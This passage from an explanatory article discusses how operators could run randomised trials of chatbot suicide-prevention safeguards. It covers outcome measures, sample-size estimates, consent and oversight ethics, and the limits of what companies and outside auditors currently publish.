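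An operator can test timing by randomising each occasion instead of each user. A banner might appear immediately on one occasion and after the chatbot's next reply on another. Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial, and *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) cites a pilot trial of this kind for a brief digital exercise aimed at suicidal thoughts. This design suits outcomes within minutes or hours, such as whether the person opens a helpline page. It can't show which version prevents more suicide attempts over a year, because each person gets both.

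A company can also test a new feature by releasing it to users in a random order. OpenAI released Trusted Contact in stages from 7 May 2026. If it had chosen the order at random, it could have compared users who already had the feature with those still waiting. The fair comparison is between everyone who was offered the feature and everyone who wasn't, because people who name a contact probably have more support to begin with.

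That comparison needs a very large trial when few users sign up. If only 2% do, the average effect across everyone offered the feature is a fiftieth of its effect on those who use it, and a trial needs about 2,500 times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone signed up. A three-hour break reminder would also reach few teenagers. According to Geo News, OpenAI says that fewer than 2% of them use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. A trial of that reminder should therefore randomise people only when they reach three hours.

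### Choosing what to measure

The easiest outcomes to record are often the furthest from what matters.

| Outcome | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a helpline | Whether a referral leads to human help | Opening a helpline page isn't the same as calling |
| Return to the conversation | Whether a safeguard drives people away | Returning can be a sign of trust or of dependence |
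| Later distress | Whether people feel better days or weeks afterwards | People may have learned to hide their distress |
| Complaints | Whether false alarms upset people | Many unhappy users leave without complaining |
| Linked health records | Hospital treatment for self-harm, and deaths | Records miss people who never seek treatment |

In a study of ResourceBot, an automated tool that encourages people at risk of suicide to use crisis services, participants looked up services far more often than they reported using them. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports that participants made 199 selections from an always-available list of services to read about, but daily surveys recorded only three uses and the follow-up survey recorded none. The most common reason for not using a service was that the person didn't think it would help.

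Later distress is difficult to measure with the operator's own classifier. If a new alert made users afraid to mention suicide, the classifier would flag fewer of them and the alert would appear to have worked. Giving a random sample of each group a short questionnaire would be better, but frightened users might avoid that too. Health records don't have this problem, because a hospital admission doesn't depend on what a person is willing to tell a chatbot.

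### How many users a trial needs

Rare outcomes require very large trials. If *p*₁ is the yearly rate in one group and *p*₂ is the rate in the other, the number of users needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none.

| Outcome | Yearly rate | Relative fall | Users needed in each group |
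|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt, reported in a survey | 0.5% | 5% | 1.2 million |
| Suicide attempt, recorded by a hospital | 0.175% | 5% | 3.5 million |
| Suicide | 0.01% | 5% | 61 million |
| Suicide | 0.01% | 2% | 389 million |
| Suicide among flagged users | 0.14% | 19% | 290,000 |

The 0.5% is close to the rate in a 2020 US survey, in which more than a million adults reported a suicide attempt in the past year. The 0.175% is the rate of hospital-treated attempts that Ross and colleagues used. A trial that relies on hospital records therefore has to be nearly three times as large, though the records are harder to distort than self-reports.

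OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. A trial that could detect a 5% fall in suicides would need about a tenth of those users. Detecting the 2% effect of the universal safeguard in the worked comparison would require about two-thirds of them for a year. Finding that many users would be easier than learning what happened to them, because they live in many countries and an account may not contain a real name.

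The last row applies the targeted safeguard to the first column of the comparison, where about 14 of the 9,900 flagged users would otherwise die by suicide. The 19% is slightly below 20% because the safeguard does nothing for false alarms. A trial of the targeted safeguard needs less than a thousandth as many people as a trial of the universal one, although the two safeguards prevent similar numbers of deaths. An operator that demanded proof before adopting any safeguard would therefore tend to choose targeted ones simply because they are easier to test.

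A more realistic plan is to invite users in countries with good national health records to let researchers link their accounts to those records. If 12 million agreed, a trial could detect a 5% fall in hospital-treated attempts, but not in deaths. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and users who most fear being watched would be the least likely to take part.

### The ethics of such trials

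Randomising users in a crisis can be acceptable when nobody knows which of two banners works better, or whether an alert helps users more than it frightens them, because neither group is knowingly given worse protection. No operator should randomly allow its chatbot to encourage self-harm in order to measure the damage, and both groups should keep every safeguard they already have.

Operators already change their safeguards for millions of people at a time, and without a comparison group they may not notice when a change harms people. They probably would have missed the increase in self-harm in Simon and colleagues' trial. This is a strong argument for testing, but trials still need consent. A person who accepts a chatbot's terms of service hasn't knowingly joined a study of suicide prevention. A company could also use the same methods to find the wording that keeps distressed people talking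 longest.

Asking for consent during a crisis would be intrusive and might put people off getting help. For a trial of alerts or health records, the operator could ask all users when they open an account or change their settings. An independent ethics committee might reasonably waive consent for a small change to a banner, provided the operator told users that such tests take place and let them opt out. Teenagers need more protection, but requiring a parent's permission would exclude those who can't safely tell their parents. These teenagers may be among the most important people to include.

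Someone outside the company should also be able to stop a trial. Unlike the safety board in Simon and colleagues' trial, a board for a chatbot trial should see results for all participants according to the group they were randomly assigned to. An outside research body could link participants to their health records, so that the operator never learns which of its users have been in hospital.

### What companies publish now

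No large operator appears to have published a randomised trial of a crisis safeguard that measured self-harm or suicide as an outcome. OpenAI's October 2026 figures for teenagers cover time spent, breaks taken and the use of learning tools. California will soon require yearly counts of crisis referrals, but not data on what happened afterwards.

Outsiders can check some of the companies' promises by creating test accounts. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of its version for teenagers. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, partly because alerts to parents failed to arrive. Such tests can show that an alert didn't work, but not whether a working alert would have made a real teenager safer.

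The audit of Ash is a better model for what a company could publish, because it used real conversations and reported the uncertainty in its results. Stamatis and colleagues estimated that between three and about five or six of the 20,000 conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury but no crisis resources. Large operators could publish the same estimate for their own chatbots, along with the number of flags at each threshold and the share of those flags that reviewers judged correct.

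Even this audit measured only whether the user received crisis resources. In one of the three conversations it counted as failures, the chatbot calmed the user without mentioning a helpline. The user wrote afterwards that they felt much better and the urge to self-harm had gone.
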